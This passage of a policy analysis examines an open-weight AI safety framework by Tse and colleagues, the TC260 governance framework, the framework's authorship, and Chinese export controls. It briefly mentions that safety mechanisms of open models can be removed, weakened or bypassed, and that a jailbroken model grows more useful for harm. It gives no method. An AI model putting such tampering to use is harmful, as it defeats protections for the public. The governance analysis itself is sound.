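Tse and colleagues draw on TC260's governance framework, a separate document from the Shanghai framework, for the idea of sharing responsibility with others. They say version 2.0 advises model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses, but they cite version 3.0. The committee released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so it is uncertain which edition they were summarising. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) had already pointed to growing worry about the abuse of open models. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that the safety mechanisms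 of open-source models may be 解除、削弱或绕过 ("removed, weakened or bypassed"), and that nobody can update or repair every copy. In the same passage, it criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards. The warning about open models supports the reasoning of Tse and colleagues, but neither it nor the advice they summarise sets a capability level at which developers must withhold weights.

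### Who wrote the rules and whom they bind

Five of the eight named contributors to the open-weight framework work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai. A developer's involvement helps because its staff know which tests are practical, and the company will find it harder to dismiss rules it helped write. But Z.ai has an interest in rules that its own releases satisfy. Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to illustrate careful release, and a competitor's model, DeepSeek-R1, to illustrate how better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful for harm. The point about R1 is fair and draws on DeepSeek's own paper, while the account of GLM-5.3 relies on Z.ai's announcement.

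Outsiders influenced the text before publication. Concordia AI held a workshop in Paris and another with the research organisation FAR.AI in Shanghai. Stephen Casper, who led the 2026 review of open-weight safety research, was among those who gave feedback. There seems to be no published outside assessment of the finished framework yet, and Concordia AI's newsletter had not covered the framework by late November.

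The rules are recommendations that no developer has to follow, and Tse and colleagues do not report that any company, including Z.ai, has adopted them. The zone table requires documentation but does not require the developer to publish its rating or its tampering test results. Tse and colleagues also recommend giving auditors full access before release, which would be a real check if the auditors could publish their findings.

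Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the original developer, the person who altered the model or the platform that distributed it should be responsible if someone retrains a published model for an attack. They note that under European rules, a company that modifies a model significantly enough becomes its new provider, but that is of little help against an anonymous attacker.

The government is putting stronger pressure on Chinese developers. In October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that developers then began releasing models with weaker offensive abilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without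 publishing the weights. These decisions fit the open-weight framework's advice to act before release, but Ding and Anderson connect them to the proposed ban and do not mention the zones.

The government does not oppose open weights in general. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* relays a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration procedure and then open-sourced models and licensed them abroad. The ministry also promised simpler authorisation for exports of open-source technology. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that officials may introduce 分级管理 ("tiered governance") for open-weight models. If the tiers depended on what a model can do after tampering, they could make something like the zone rules compulsory. The report on DeepSeek and MiniMax does not mention such a test as part of registration.
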